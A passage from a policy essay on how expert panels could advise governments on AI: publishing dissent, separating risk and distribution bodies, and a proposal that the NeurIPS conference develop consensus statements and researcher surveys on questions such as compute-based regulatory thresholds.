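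The main objection to publishing dissent is that people with interests to protect can dissent whenever it suits them. On a panel of 40, a footnote from one member who works for a technology company could get as much press attention as the agreement of the other 39. Fossil fuel companies spent years making a small amount of scientific disagreement about climate change look large. A panel could limit this by requiring each dissenter to cite evidence and by printing how many members supported each dissent.

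Naming dissenters also isn't safe for everyone. A member living under a government that punishes critics may stay silent rather than sign a footnote about state surveillance. The panel would have to allow some anonymous objections, even though readers couldn't then check who employed the objector.

### Separate bodies for risk and distribution

Governments could instead have one body estimate dangers and another study who gains and who loses. A dispute about money would then be less likely to undermine trust in the findings on biological weapons, and each body could recruit the specialists it needed. The AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel have already moved some way towards this arrangement, though the panel also covers risk.

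AI risk researchers often work within such a limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what researchers would need to know before they could reliably quantify the dangers of AI. It concentrates on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, and leaves out job losses and biased algorithms.

Even so, Jackson and colleagues found that technical and governance questions were "tightly coupled". They couldn't cleanly separate how to build a risk model from who should build it, who should check it and how much companies should disclose. An AI company that models the danger of its own product chooses which attacks to include. A body that estimated only risk would still have to decide whether to trust the company's estimate, and would soon be discussing who controls the evidence.

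The effects of a policy are just as hard to divide between the two bodies. The number of people a cyberattack would harm depends partly on which countries can afford good defences, so the risk body would need facts about distribution. Neither body would be responsible for weighing a rule's safety benefits against its drawbacks for users. Governments could also join only the body whose findings they liked. A third body could combine the results, as the IPCC does for its working groups, but it would face the same disputes that the separation was meant to avoid.

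### A consensus from a research conference

Bommasani would rather leave governments out of the process, and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, develop and publish scientific consensus on questions that matter for policy. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. It could try this cheaply with a standing working group, a special category of papers, or public debates with surveys of what researchers think. Bommasani wrote before the UN AI Panel had formed, and considered the AI Safety Report the best summary of the evidence but not a place where researchers could work out their disagreements.

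A conference has no member governments to lose, so it could be more open about values than an intergovernmental body. But Bommasani proposes starting with narrower questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a law to depend on, and how lawmakers should decide which models a rule covers. President Biden's executive order, for example, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but researchers still disagree about whether computing power is a good guide to danger.

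Bommasani sets aside broader questions, such as whether governments should regulate AI now, because they depend more on ideology. But the choice of a threshold also affects who bears the burden of regulation. A legal threshold based on computing power applies mainly to the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, while one based on test results could also cover a small laboratory whose cheap model turns out to be dangerous. Researchers can agree about which measure predicts harm better and still disagree about how much of the burden a small laboratory should bear.

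The most serious objection is that AI companies help to fund NeurIPS, and their employees make up much of its attendance and part of its leadership. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this the way it already manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic. A conflict over a paper usually involves a few people, who can step aside, but a legal threshold could affect every large AI company at the conference.

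Bommasani also expects some researchers to say that they disagree too much to reach a consensus, and answers that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely too. But critics of the IPCC have pointed out that seeking consensus can make projections too cautious. Bommasani acknowledges that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus statement might leave out much of what most worries some governments.

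The surveys may be the most useful part of the proposal, because they don't require anyone to agree. The conference could publish separate results for people who work at AI companies, people at universities and people from poorer countries. If company employees were the only group to think a threshold was too strict, a government could take that into account when setting one.
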